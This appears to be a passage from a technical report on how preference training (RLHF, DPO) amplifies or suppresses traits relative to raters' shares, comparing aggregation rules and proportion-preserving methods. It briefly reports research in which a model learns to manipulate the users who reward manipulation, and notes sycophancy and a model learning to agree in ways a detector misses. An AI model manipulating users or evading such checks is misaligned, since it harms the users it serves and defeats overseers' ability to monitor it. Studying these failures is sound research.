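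The effect of changing the rater pool also depends on how close the raters are to an even split. Suppose that 66% of one group and 56% of another prefer the warm reply, and a developer increases the first group from 20% of the pool to 70%. The share of the pool that prefers the warm reply rises from 58% to 63%. For a model that starts at 50% warm replies, the optimum at β = 0.1 rises from 96% to over 99%, a difference few users would notice.

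Now suppose the two groups' figures are 56% and 46%. The same change in the pool raises the preference share from 48% to 53%, and the trained rate rises from 31% to 77%. The groups are ten points apart in both examples, but here the change turns a minority preference into a majority one. A developer with a limited budget for recruiting a better pool would learn most from checking the traits that almost evenly divide the current raters.

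A small group can also have disproportionate influence if the model can recognise its members. Marcus Williams and colleagues showed in 2024, using simulated users, that a model trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate the few users who reward manipulation and behave normally with everyone else. The formula allows for this because it has a separate preference share for each prompt. If a message reveals that its writer loves flattery, and people who write such messages reward it, the model can learn to flatter them even if all other raters are indifferent to flattery.

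### Raters who disagree with themselves

Two pools with identical demographics can still differ in how reliable their members are. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent raters reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. They also measured how often people contradicted themselves in PRISM, using 683 cases in which one person had scored two identical or nearly identical exchanges on a 100-point scale. In a fifth of these cases, the scores were at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot scores of 10, 50 and 100 for answering "Hello" with the same friendly greeting on three occasions.

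Some of this variation may be reasonable. People in PRISM compare several models' replies to their opening message side by side, so a plain greeting can deserve a lower score when a better one appears next to it. That explanation doesn't apply to PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, about 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

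Random inconsistency among raters has little effect when the majority is clear. If a fifth of raters choose by coin toss, a preference share of 60% falls to 58%. At β = 0.1, the optimum for a model that starts at 50% would then be 96% instead of 98%.

In PluriHarms, however, the less consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. Removing inconsistent raters therefore makes the pool stricter as well as more reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues take this link as evidence that inconsistency is not ordinary noise, but it may partly result from how consistency is measured. Someone who rates almost every prompt 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can vary in both directions, so filtering for consistency may partly select for severe raters.

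Demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid it by recruiting different kinds of people. Filtering has to rely on the ratings themselves, and it is already common. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits, for reasons such as failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving the same rating on all five qualities. Such rules are sensible, but they also affect whose preferences the model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering for consistency would produce a better reward model.

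Researchers have measured how wording affects ratings, but the effects of rater fatigue and stress on chatbot training have only been proposed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that the same workers may move between labelling disturbing material and ranking ordinary replies, and that strain from one job could affect their choices in the other. The reward model would then learn an average of rested and strained judgements. If raters chose the warm reply 46% of the time when rested and 56% when strained, and half the comparisons came from each state, they would choose it 51% of the time overall. Training would then favour warmth, even though the same raters would more often choose the other reply when rested.

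However, most public evidence of strain concerns people who label harmful content rather than those who rank chatbot replies. Available datasets usually don't record how long a rater had been working or what they had seen earlier. A developer could test the idea cheaply by giving raters the same pairs at the start and end of a shift.

### Language models as raters

Some of the raters for recent models are language models, as with UltraFeedback and part of the data for Olmo 3 Instruct. A developer who uses a model as a rater takes on preferences it learned from its training text and from its own developer's raters. The new developer never chose those raters and usually can't identify them.

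Findings differ on whose judgements these models resemble. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared several models' labels with those of people from different groups and found no general tendency to agree with one group more than others. In one dataset, the models were less likely to agree with men, White people and college-educated people, but the pattern changed from dataset to dataset. Within a dataset, different models mostly agreed with the same groups, so agreement may depend more on the task or the people who labelled the data than on the choice of model.

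*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reports a more consistent gap. Lai and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters on four content moderation datasets. They concentrated on "ghost predictions", labels that the model gives but no human annotator chose for the text. The larger models were more confident in these predictions than the smaller ones. By comparing patterns of mismatch, Lai and colleagues also found that all four models diverged consistently from certain demographic groups, and they suspect that the pretraining text is responsible.

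The two findings are compatible, because one concerns agreement over all texts and the other focuses on texts where the model disagreed with everyone. In three of the four datasets, each text had only about six annotators, who typically left about half of the four or five possible labels unused. A seventh annotator might well have chosen one of those, which makes ghost predictions less surprising. A fair comparison would count how often each human annotator gives a label that no one else gave. Both studies concern labels for harmful content, and a model's preferences between two helpful replies could follow a different pattern.

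Amplification depends on how strongly a judge prefers a trait, as well as on where that preference comes from. GPT-4 Turbo preferred bold text 89.5% of the time, compared with a rough estimate of 63% for Chatbot Arena users. A reward model fitted to GPT-4 Turbo's preference would give bold text about four times the score advantage of one fitted to the users' preference. Training on GPT-4 Turbo's choices at β = 0.1 would therefore spread bold text about as strongly as training on the users' choices at β = 0.025.

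A judge model that has been through preference training may also pass on a preference that its training amplified. As calculated earlier, training at β = 0.1 can turn a 55% preference for warm replies into a model that is warm 88% of the time. If this model then serves as a judge and picks the warm reply as often as it would write one, a second model trained on its choices in the same way will practically always be warm. The second developer would see that the judge strongly and consistently prefers warm replies, but could not tell from its ratings that people had been almost evenly divided.

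Developers can guide a model judge with written principles instead of relying on its own taste, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Ali and colleagues object that this method bypasses disagreement among people by fixing the values in advance. Developers still have to decide whose values count, but they now do so by choosing who writes the principles. The judge's own habits still determine its ratings where the principles leave a question open. For example, a rule that replies should be considerate doesn't settle whether the panicking presenter should get the warm reply or the blunt one.

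## How do the rules for combining ratings decide which trait wins?

The same ratings can produce a warm model or a blunt one, depending on how the developer combines them. Many developers never choose a rule for combining ratings, but fitting a reward model applies one anyway.

### A reward model is a voting rule

Suppose that raters compare three replies to the panicking presenter: the warm one, the blunt one and a curt "You'll be fine." Of the raters, 60% like the warm reply best, then the blunt one, then the curt one. The other 40% can't stand sympathy from a machine. They put the blunt reply first, the curt one second and the warm one last. Every rater always chooses according to their own ranking, which gives these results:

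| Reply | Wins against warm | Wins against blunt | Wins against curt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Blunt | 40% | | 100% | 1.4 |
| Curt | 40% | 0% | | 0.4 |

Raters prefer the warm reply to each of the other two by 60 to 40. But if the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair and fits a reward model to them, the blunt reply, which a minority of raters rank first, gets the highest score, 0.31 above the warm one. If a language model starts out giving all three replies equally often, training at β = 0.1 would make it give the blunt reply 95% of the time and the warm one 5% of the time.

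Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that reward models in general rank responses by their *Borda count*, the average rate at which a response wins against the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

This happens because fitting adjusts the scores until each response's total wins predicted by the Bradley-Terry model match its actual total. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so its predicted total, and therefore its actual total, must be higher. The model can still mispredict individual pairs. In the example, no set of scores reproduces all three win rates, and the best fit predicts that raters choose the warm reply over the blunt one 42% of the time instead of the actual 60%.

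The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score. Under these assumptions, DPO produces the same ranking as the reward model. A real reward model has to generalise from one response to another, so it will follow the Borda count only roughly.

### The deciding vote of an unpopular reply

No rater ranks the curt reply first, and the trained model almost never gives it, but including it in the comparisons changes which reply wins. Without it, the warm reply wins by 60 to 40, and the model is warm nearly every time, as in the earlier two-reply example. Warmth has a preference share of 60% in both cases, because warm replies win 60% of their comparisons with other replies. So we can't tell from the preference share alone whether training will amplify a trait or nearly remove it.

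The developer doesn't have to remove the curt reply entirely to change the winner. Suppose the two replies in each comparison come at random from a pool, and a share c of the pool is curt. Counting a reply as beating its own copy half the time,

blunt's Borda count − warm's Borda count = 0.4 × c − 0.1 × (1 − c)

This is positive when c is above 20%. With 25% curt replies in the pool, training favours bluntness, and with 15% it favours warmth. When developers fill the pool with the model's own replies, as they often do, the model's starting habits affect the reward model's ranking as well as the KL penalty.

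When raters pick the best of several replies, the reward model can learn to favor the style that fewer people prefer. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) used answers to questions such as whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5's answers tended to be concise and GPT-4's more informative. When each question came with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the reward model could learn to score GPT-3.5's answers higher even though a large majority preferred GPT-4's.

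A trait that most raters prefer can lose because of vote splitting. If 70% of raters want an informative answer and choose at random among three that are nearly alike, each of those gets about 23% of the votes, while the one concise answer gets 30%. The standard model then scores the concise answer highest, because it assumes that adding a near-copy of one answer takes votes from every answer in equal proportion. Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced when raters compare two replies at a time. InstructGPT's raters saw up to nine replies, but they ranked them all instead of choosing one, so the concise answer in this example would have lost to each informative answer by 70 to 30.

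### What comparisons leave out

The blunt reply may be the right winner, depending on how much raters value each reply. If each rater gets a utility of 1 from their favourite reply, 0.5 from their second choice and 0 from their last, the blunt reply averages 0.7 and the warm one 0.6, because nobody ranks the blunt reply last. But if the 60% get only 0.1 from the blunt reply, and the 40% get 0.9 from the curt one, the averages are 0.6 for warm, 0.46 for blunt and 0.36 for curt. Both cases produce the same comparisons and the same reward model.

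In the second case, the majority in every pair favours the reply with the higher average utility, yet the reward model still ranks the blunt reply first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this can happen and that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. The reward model's ranking does match that order when raters' disagreement is random noise of the same kind for every response.

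Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users find the information a small nuisance, worth −1, and the other 20% value it at 10. Mentioning the grant has an average value of +1.2 but wins only 20% of comparisons, so training at β = 0.1 would almost eliminate mentions of the grant.

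Borda count ignores how strongly raters feel because it replaces each rater's utility for a response with that response's percentile in the rater's own ranking. A student who can't afford college without a grant, and so strongly prefers a response that mentions it, counts no more than one who slightly prefers a different response. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can also be a safeguard, since a rule that gave more weight to stronger preferences could let a few extremists determine how the model behaves.

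Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the presenter example, if just over a third of the raters who like warmth pretended to prefer the curt reply to the blunt one, the blunt reply's total would fall below 1.2 and the warm reply would win. A contractor who sees isolated pairs and never learns how the company uses the ratings is unlikely to try this. Users who rate a public chatbot and share a cause have more opportunity and motive to do it.

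### Five rules, one set of raters

The table compares the rules in the presenter example, assuming strong optimisation, equally common pairs and rater utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Rule | Outcome with the curt reply | Outcome without it |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, or DPO | Blunt | Warm |
| Majority label for each pair | Warm | Warm |
| Average of the raters' scores | Blunt | Blunt |
| Nash learning, or maximal lotteries | Warm | Warm |
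| Worst-off group first | Blunt two thirds of the time, warm one third | The same |

*Majority labels* replace the raters' votes on each pair with the winner. A reward model trained on them learns that the warm reply always beats both others, so the curt reply no longer affects the result. But the labels discard the size of the majority. A 51 to 49 split looks the same as a unanimous vote, and the fitted score gap grows without limit, as it does when a dataset contains a single judgement on a pair.

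*Averaging scores* does take account of how strongly people feel, and removing the curt reply leaves the other averages unchanged. But it requires raters to use the scale in the same way. If the 60% gave the blunt reply 0.2 instead of 0.5, its average would fall from 0.7 to 0.52 and the warm reply would win. Some of those raters might score it lower because they dislike it more, and others because they use the extremes of any scale.

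*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not score replies individually. It treats training as a game between two players, each of whom chooses how often to give each reply. A player's payoff is the share of raters who prefer their reply minus the share who prefer the opponent's. The trained model is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Without a KL penalty, the result is the same as under *maximal lotteries*, a voting rule Peter Fishburn described in 1984. In the example, the unbeatable strategy is to always give the warm reply, because raters prefer it 60 to 40 over either rival.

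So Nash learning also always picks a reply that 60% of raters prefer to each alternative. It mixes replies only when none of them beats all the others. Suppose 40% of raters rank the replies warm, blunt, curt; 35% rank them blunt, curt, warm; and 25% rank them curt, warm, blunt. Then warm beats blunt by 65 to 35, blunt beats curt by 75 to 25, and curt beats warm by 60 to 40. The maximal lottery picks warm 50% of the time, blunt 20% and curt 30%. Such a mixture keeps several replies in use, but not in proportion to how many raters rank each one first. Here curt appears more often than blunt, although fewer raters rank it first.

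*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) aims to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. A model that is always warm gives 0 to the 40% who prefer bluntness, and a model that is always blunt gives 0.5 to the other 60%. Being blunt two thirds of the time and warm one third gives both groups an average of 0.67, the best the worse-off group can get. Group size doesn't affect this mix, so the model would still be blunt two thirds of the time if only 1% of people preferred bluntness. The rule keeps minority preferences from being ignored, but it can amplify a small group's taste far more than a reward model amplifies a majority's. The result also depends heavily on how the developer divides people into groups.

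A less drastic way to protect a minority is to have the reward model record disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged half the pairs by which reply was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored a harmful reply above a safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Ranking replies by the bottom of their range lowered this to 13.4%, because a helpful but harmful reply has a wide range. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This caution suits harmful requests, but it penalises any reply that raters disagree about. If the same method were applied to opinions, it would favour replies that nobody objects to.

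### How much welfare can a rule lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost when a method learns only from comparisons. They assume that each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each reply and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap in scores is k times the gap in utility. The larger k is, the more reliably people choose the reply they like better. (They call it β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) At k = 5, a person who gets a utility of 1 from one reply and 0 from the other picks the better one 99.3% of the time. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population on which it does worst. A perfect method has a distortion of 1, and a distortion of 2 means that people could get as little as half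 the achievable average utility.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

or about 2.5 at k = 5. To see why, suppose that 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one particular reply and nothing from the many others. The remaining 80% get 0.1 from each of the others and nothing from that one. At k = 5, every pair of replies splits the users almost exactly 50 to 50, so the comparisons contain no clue to which reply is special. Its average utility is 0.2, while every other reply has 0.08.

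The bound grows with k, so the worst case gets worse as people choose more reliably. If people choose a little randomly, votes give some information about how strong a preference is, because a weak preference produces a vote near 50 to 50 and a strong one a vote near 100 to 0. That information is lost if people always choose what they like better.

The methods differ in how close they come to this limit. The table gives the bounds for large k.

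| Method | No limit on divergence from the reference model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about k, at most of order k² | Grows at least exponentially with k |

Nash learning is therefore as good as any method can be in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues derive this from the game, in which an unbeatable strategy wins at least half its comparisons with every policy the limit allows. Those policies include the one that would make people happiest, and a policy that wins at least half its comparisons with that one can't be very much worse.

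RLHF with a KL penalty does badly when raters mostly judge replies that the model can't write. Suppose that 95% of users get a utility of 1 from an excellent reply, 0.2 from a mediocre one and 0 from an eccentric one, while the other 5% get 1 from the eccentric reply and 0 from the rest. Excellent replies make up 95% of the pool used for comparisons, perhaps because a stronger model wrote them, but the model in training almost never produces one, so training mainly shifts it between mediocre and eccentric replies. At k = 5, users prefer the mediocre reply to the eccentric one 69% of the time. The reward model still scores the eccentric reply higher, because it beats excellent replies 5.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the mediocre reply. With a small enough KL penalty, the model gives eccentric replies almost every time, and average utility is 0.05, compared with 0.19 for mediocre replies.

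This is the problem of the curt reply again, but worse, because the model couldn't give the reply that distorted the ranking even if that reply were the best. A developer can guard against this by comparing replies that the model itself writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion is in that case, and know only that it is at least as large as it is without a limit. If the developer also chooses which replies to pair, instead of drawing each one independently, the distortion has no upper bound.

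These results are for the worst possible population, so they don't show how much welfare a typical chatbot's users lose. They also assume that one person's utility can be compared with another's. A method with low distortion can still amplify a majority preference. For example, Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion but gives the 60% their favourite every time.

Much of the loss comes from using a single policy for everyone. If the model could tell the presenter's two camps apart, it could be warm to the 60% and blunt to the 40%, and everybody would get their first choice. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the bound for Nash learning to every group in a list at once, using a policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to.

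When groups don't overlap, the developer can easily run Nash learning on each. Overlapping groups are harder, because a user who is young, religious and a programmer belongs to three groups but can receive only one reply. Ten overlapping groups allow up to 1,024 combinations, and most would contain too few people to learn from, so the algorithm keeps one policy per group. It combines the policies of the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's single comparison. The data requirement rises only slowly with the number of groups, but halving the size of the smallest group doubles the data needed. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite reply that the model can give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

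Brodkey and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of four coffees. They gave the algorithm one simulated comparison per person and measured how well each group fared using ratings they had held back. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, so that group got about 93% of what its best single policy would have given it, rather than 78%. Choosing among four coffees is far simpler than choosing among all possible replies to a prompt, and the simulated choices followed the ratings more closely than real choices would. The method also works only if group membership is related to taste, which the studies of raters' backgrounds give some reason to doubt.

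### Tests of the rules on real ratings

Ali and colleagues also used their toxicity ratings to compare several rules, again training the same seven models with DPO. The table shows how far toxicity fell compared with the untrained models. The label counts are estimates based on the size of the full dataset and the rate of disagreement.

| Rule | Labels left | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
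| Average the ratings of each reply | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | About 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information, which majority voting and consensus filtering suppress. But the datasets differ greatly in size, and they did not compare the rules on equal numbers of examples.

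The runs with one rater per reply are close to that missing control. Choosing a rater at random keeps the mix of opinions the same on average but discards about two thirds of the data. The reduction was still 0.096 smaller than with the full dataset. With majority voting it was 0.084 smaller, so the loss of data alone could explain that shortfall.

Majority voting also often produced no winner, because each reply had only about three raters, who usually disagreed. When every rater gave a different answer, the researchers broke the tie by picking one of the answers at random. This is equivalent to picking one rater at random, which would explain why the two results are so similar. With twenty raters per reply, majority voting might do much better.

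The number of labels can't explain everything, because averaging left just as few and did nearly as well as keeping every rating. An average draws on all three raters, so one person's odd judgement affects it less. But it erases disagreement as thoroughly as a majority vote does, since one person's lowest rating and another's highest average out to neutral. Its success suggests that the benefit came from using every rater's judgement, whether or not the training data still showed their disagreement.

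Training on only the unanimous replies gave the worst results, but that dataset was about a seventh the size of each of the three datasets with one label per reply. Unanimous replies are probably also the clearest cases, so a model trained on them learns little about borderline ones. Training on 260 random replies with all their ratings would show how much of the shortfall comes from the dataset's size.

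These reductions don't measure how faithfully a model represents its raters, because a rule that counted only the ratings of the strictest raters might lower toxicity more than any of the five.

The rating scale matters for the same reasons. Ali and colleagues converted the five-point ratings into three points (disagree, neutral, agree) and into two, dropping the neutral ratings. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The two-point version again has less data, so its result reflects both the scale and the smaller dataset. The three-point version keeps every rating but loses some preferences, because DPO can learn only from replies that scored differently. For example, if a rater strongly disagrees that one reply is toxic and merely disagrees that another is, that preference disappears on the three-point scale. Coarse scales therefore lose mild preferences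 first, and the model learns mostly from pairs about which raters felt strongly.

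## Can training keep traits at their frequency among raters, and should it?

In theory, training can keep a trait at the frequency that raters' choices imply. Researchers have proposed changing the penalty, replacing the single reward model, imitating people's answers directly, and penalising one trait at a time. Whether a developer should aim for those proportions depends on whether the trait is, for example, a drug dose or a tone of voice.

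### Giving variety its own weight

Soft preference learning, which Slocum and colleagues propose, splits the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights. The training goal becomes

average score + α × (entropy of the model's replies) − β × (cross-entropy with the reference model)

The entropy term rewards variety, and the cross-entropy term penalises replies that the reference model would be unlikely to write. If α equals β, the two together are the ordinary KL penalty. With two possible replies and a preference share of p, the optimum is

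trained odds = (starting odds)^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

Setting α to 1 stops the sharpening of the raters' odds, and keeping β small makes the starting odds hardly matter. The table applies this to the panicking presenter's model, with a starting rate of 30%, a preference share of 60% and β = 0.1.

| α | Power applied to the raters' odds | Warm replies at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary penalty) | 10 | 96% |
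| 0.2 | 5 | 83% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 58% |

Under the ordinary penalty, β = 1 would leave the model warm only 39% of the time, because of its low starting rate.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF with β at 0.1 and α between 0.1 and 1.1. When they asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the ordinary DPO model often reused the name Amelia. Doubling α brought in other names and family relationships. Raising the sampling temperature also added variety but produced strings of non-words.

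As α rose, replies became more varied but eventually worse, and the method worked best between the ordinary penalty and α = 1. Slocum and colleagues suggest noisy ratings as one reason, since a model that reproduces its raters' proportions also reproduces their mistakes. Another may be the optimum itself, where raising α from 0.1 to 1 reduces the odds between any two replies to their tenth root. A garbled reply that was a trillion times less likely than a good one becomes only 16 times less likely, and there are far more ways to garble a reply than to write a good one. Even at the highest setting, though, the models did not write mostly nonsense, so training probably stopped well short of that optimum.

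*Preference matching*, from Xiao and colleagues, drops the reference model from the penalty. They found that for the optimum to equal the reward model's own preferences, the penalty has to be the entropy term, apart from minor additions. This method is soft preference learning with α = 1 and β = 0. Each reply's probability is then proportional to e^score, so the presenter's model is warm 60% of the time whatever its starting rate. Because this penalty no longer favours natural-sounding text, Xiao and colleagues use a variant that considers only responses resembling natural language.

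In their experiments, the average divergence from the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, a smaller model from Meta. These are large improvements, but the models were still far from matching those preferences. If the reward model scored two replies equally and a model always gave the same one, its divergence would be about 0.68. The measure also compares the model with the reward model, not with the raters.

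Both methods restore proportions among individual replies, but not necessarily among traits. Suppose the model chooses between one blunt reply and four warm ones that differ only in wording, and raters prefer each warm reply to the blunt one 60% of the time. Preference matching makes each warm reply 1.5 times as likely as the blunt one, so the model is warm 86% of the time. The ordinary penalty avoids this problem because the four wordings split the probability that the model gave to warmth before training. An entropy bonus could therefore amplify any trait that can be expressed in many ways, including length, since there are more possible long replies than short ones.

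### Several reward models instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) keep the penalty but fit a small set of weighted reward functions instead of using a single score. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of replies, the weighted share of functions that score one reply higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer the warm reply, three of five equally weighted functions should score it higher.

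The developer then trains a separate model on each function and picks one at random for each conversation. Three of the models may be warm almost always and the other two almost never, but users still get a warm reply 60% of the time. Sharpening does no harm here because it happens within each model and doesn't change how often each one is picked. A small β helps because it keeps the starting rate from shifting all five models in the same direction.

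Halpern and colleagues' method requires only how the raters split on each pair, not who they were or which groups they belonged to. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of functions is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. But they prove that a set with an average squared error of ε exists and needs only on the order of 1/ε functions.

In their experiments, the sets had a lower calibration error than the best possible single function, which is easy to do. A single function can predict only that everyone prefers a reply or that nobody does, so its squared error on a 60–40 pair is at least 0.16. Two equally weighted functions that disagree would have an error of 0.01.

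Many mixtures of viewpoints fit the same comparisons, so the functions may not match any real group of people. If every rater chose bluntness four times in ten, depending on their mood, the method would still produce some consistently blunt models. A set could also include a function that most raters would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove such outliers without losing much calibration, but the guarantee is weak where raters are most divided. If the best single function disagrees with a random rater 40% of the time, another function counts as an outlier only if it disagrees more than 80% of the time.

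### Shares of first choices

An exactly proportional rule is to pick a rater at random and give the reply that this person likes best. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that no method can follow this rule from pairwise comparisons alone. Suppose half the raters rank three replies, from best to worst, as warm, blunt, curt, and the other half rank them as curt, blunt, warm. Every pair then splits evenly, just as it would if the raters were spread equally over all six possible rankings. But nobody ranks the blunt reply first in the first case, while a third of raters do in the second.

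Comparisons still limit how many raters can like a reply best. Those raters will choose it over any rival, so their share can't exceed the reply's lowest win rate. In the last section's example, the lowest win rates were 60% for the warm reply, 40% for the blunt one and zero for the curt one. The shares of first choices have to add up to 100%, so they must equal those rates. An ordinary reward model would lead to bluntness here and Nash learning to warmth, while a proportional model would use both.

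Kim and colleagues use raters' comparisons to estimate a range for the share of raters who would choose each reply first, then choose a policy close to that range. The policy gives each reply a probability of at least some fraction of that share, and it limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Developers can adjust a setting to move the policy towards the reply that beats every other. Kim and colleagues tested the method on recommendation tasks and on language models.

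Proportionality also makes the outcome less sensitive to small shifts in raters' preferences. If the share of raters who prefer a reply rises from 49% to 51%, an unpenalised reward maximiser goes from never giving that reply to always giving it, while a proportional model gives it two percentage points more often.

However, this kind of proportionality depends only on each rater's first choice. In the half-and-half example, the blunt reply is everybody's second choice, and an exactly proportional model never gives it. Each user would get their least favourite reply half the time, even if all of them would have been quite happy with the blunt one.

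### Imitating people's own answers

A developer can also go back to imitation instead of using rewards, because imitation loss is lowest when the model's frequencies match those in the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026) tests this on four small Gemma and Qwen chat models, using answers from two American surveys and the World Values Survey. The measure is how often two answers from the model match, divided by how often two people's answers match. Before this training, the median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9 in three of the four models. After training on enough survey data, all four came close to 1.

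A proof in the same paper shows that if the model's distribution is close to people's, the two match probabilities can differ only by a limited amount. But similar match probabilities don't imply similar distributions, because they don't show which answers the model gives most often.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on about 1,000 of the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected. This brought the model's answers closer to the public's on questions it had not seen, reducing the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Without fine-tuning, choosing the best single temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17, so flattening the probabilities could account for about half of the improvement. Choosing a separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11,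 but that requires already knowing how the public answered every question.

Open-ended questions were harder. Jo used *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as what people read besides books. Fine-tuning reduced the average total variation distance by only 0.07, to 0.67. The model also lost some of its creative ability on unrelated tasks, and Jo concludes that such side effects are hard to predict.

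Imitation training is meant to match traits' frequency among raters, which suits a simulated opinion poll better than a reply to the presenter. Later preference training could also undo the match, because the amplification comes from the training objective and more data doesn't remove it.

### A penalty on one trait

The methods above try to restore many proportions at once. Shapira and colleagues correct only sycophancy, by subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any reply that endorses a user's false belief. In this report's notation, the smallest penalty that prevents amplification is

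λ = β × ln(average of e^(score/β) with the trait / average of e^(score/β) without it)

or zero if this is negative. If all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies another, λ is simply the gap between them. A preference share of 56% for agreement would call for a penalty of 0.24. Their Theorem 6 proves that, of all the models no more sycophantic than the reference model, this penalty produces the one closest to the ordinary optimum. Everything else that training taught the model should therefore change as little as possible.

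When the penalty is above zero, agreement ends at its starting rate, not at the rater share. A model that endorsed half of its users' mistakes before preference training would still endorse half of them afterwards. The same algebra allows other targets. At β = 0.1, subtracting 0.28 from the score of every warm reply would leave the presenter's model warm 60% of the time, instead of 30% or 96%. The developer would need to know the target share and the starting rate, and to detect warmth reliably.

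Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a cruder agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection. Training is a harder test because the model can learn to agree in ways that the detector misses, for example through what it leaves out.

### Error and difference

Amplification is useful when raters disagree because some of them are wrong. If each rater independently identifies the correct drug dose 60% of the time, a majority of 25 raters will be right about 85% of the time. A model that kept the raters' proportions would give a wrong dose 40% of the time. But when most raters share a misconception, amplification spreads it. Keeping the proportions would spread it less, but the remedy is to use better-informed raters.

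Suppose 60% of users, like 60% of raters, prefer a warm tone and the rest prefer a blunt one, and the model can't tell which kind of user it is talking to. A model that is always warm gives 60% of users the tone they like, while one that is warm at random 60% of the time does so for only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But preferring bluntness isn't a mistake, and the advantage of proportional sampling is that users who like bluntness get it 40% of the time instead of never.

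The case for keeping traits at their frequency among raters is stronger when variety itself has value. If a thousand people ask for a story or a research idea, they are better off getting different answers, even if none of them wants a random one. Slocum and colleagues found that variety also helped on the hardest math problems, where more varied models were more likely than ordinary DPO models to find a solution within 128 attempts. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

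### What raters are there to do

Coyne argues that how to treat disagreement among raters depends on their role. If they extend the designers' own judgement, a 60–40 split means only that some raters have misread what the designers want, so the designers have no reason to preserve it and can remove raters who diverge too far. Coyne puts style in this category because no fact settles whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and a company has an interest in how its product addresses people. On this view, a developer may choose to make its model warm to every presenter.

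Raters can instead supply evidence. If they are judging a fact such as a drug dose, the developer should choose people with relevant expertise and can usually train on the majority's answer. If they are judging whether a community finds a phrase offensive, they should represent that community, and the developer wants to know how they split. Coyne therefore recommends giving the reward model the percentage who find the phrase offensive instead of a yes or no, though training at a small β would still sharpen that percentage.

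In the third role, authority, a representative group of raters acts as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks the public should have a say in how the model handles the controversy.

Giving raters authority over a model's traits does not necessarily mean keeping those traits in proportion to raters' preferences. Legislatures usually decide by majority, and a law that passes with 55% of the vote applies every time. Coyne calls majority rule the default here, and notes that it is easier to justify when people who lose one vote can win others. But raters who compare two replies have not voted on a rule. A person can prefer the warm reply to the blunt one without wanting the model to be warm to everybody. A developer who wants raters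 to decide how often a trait should appear would have to ask them how often they want it.

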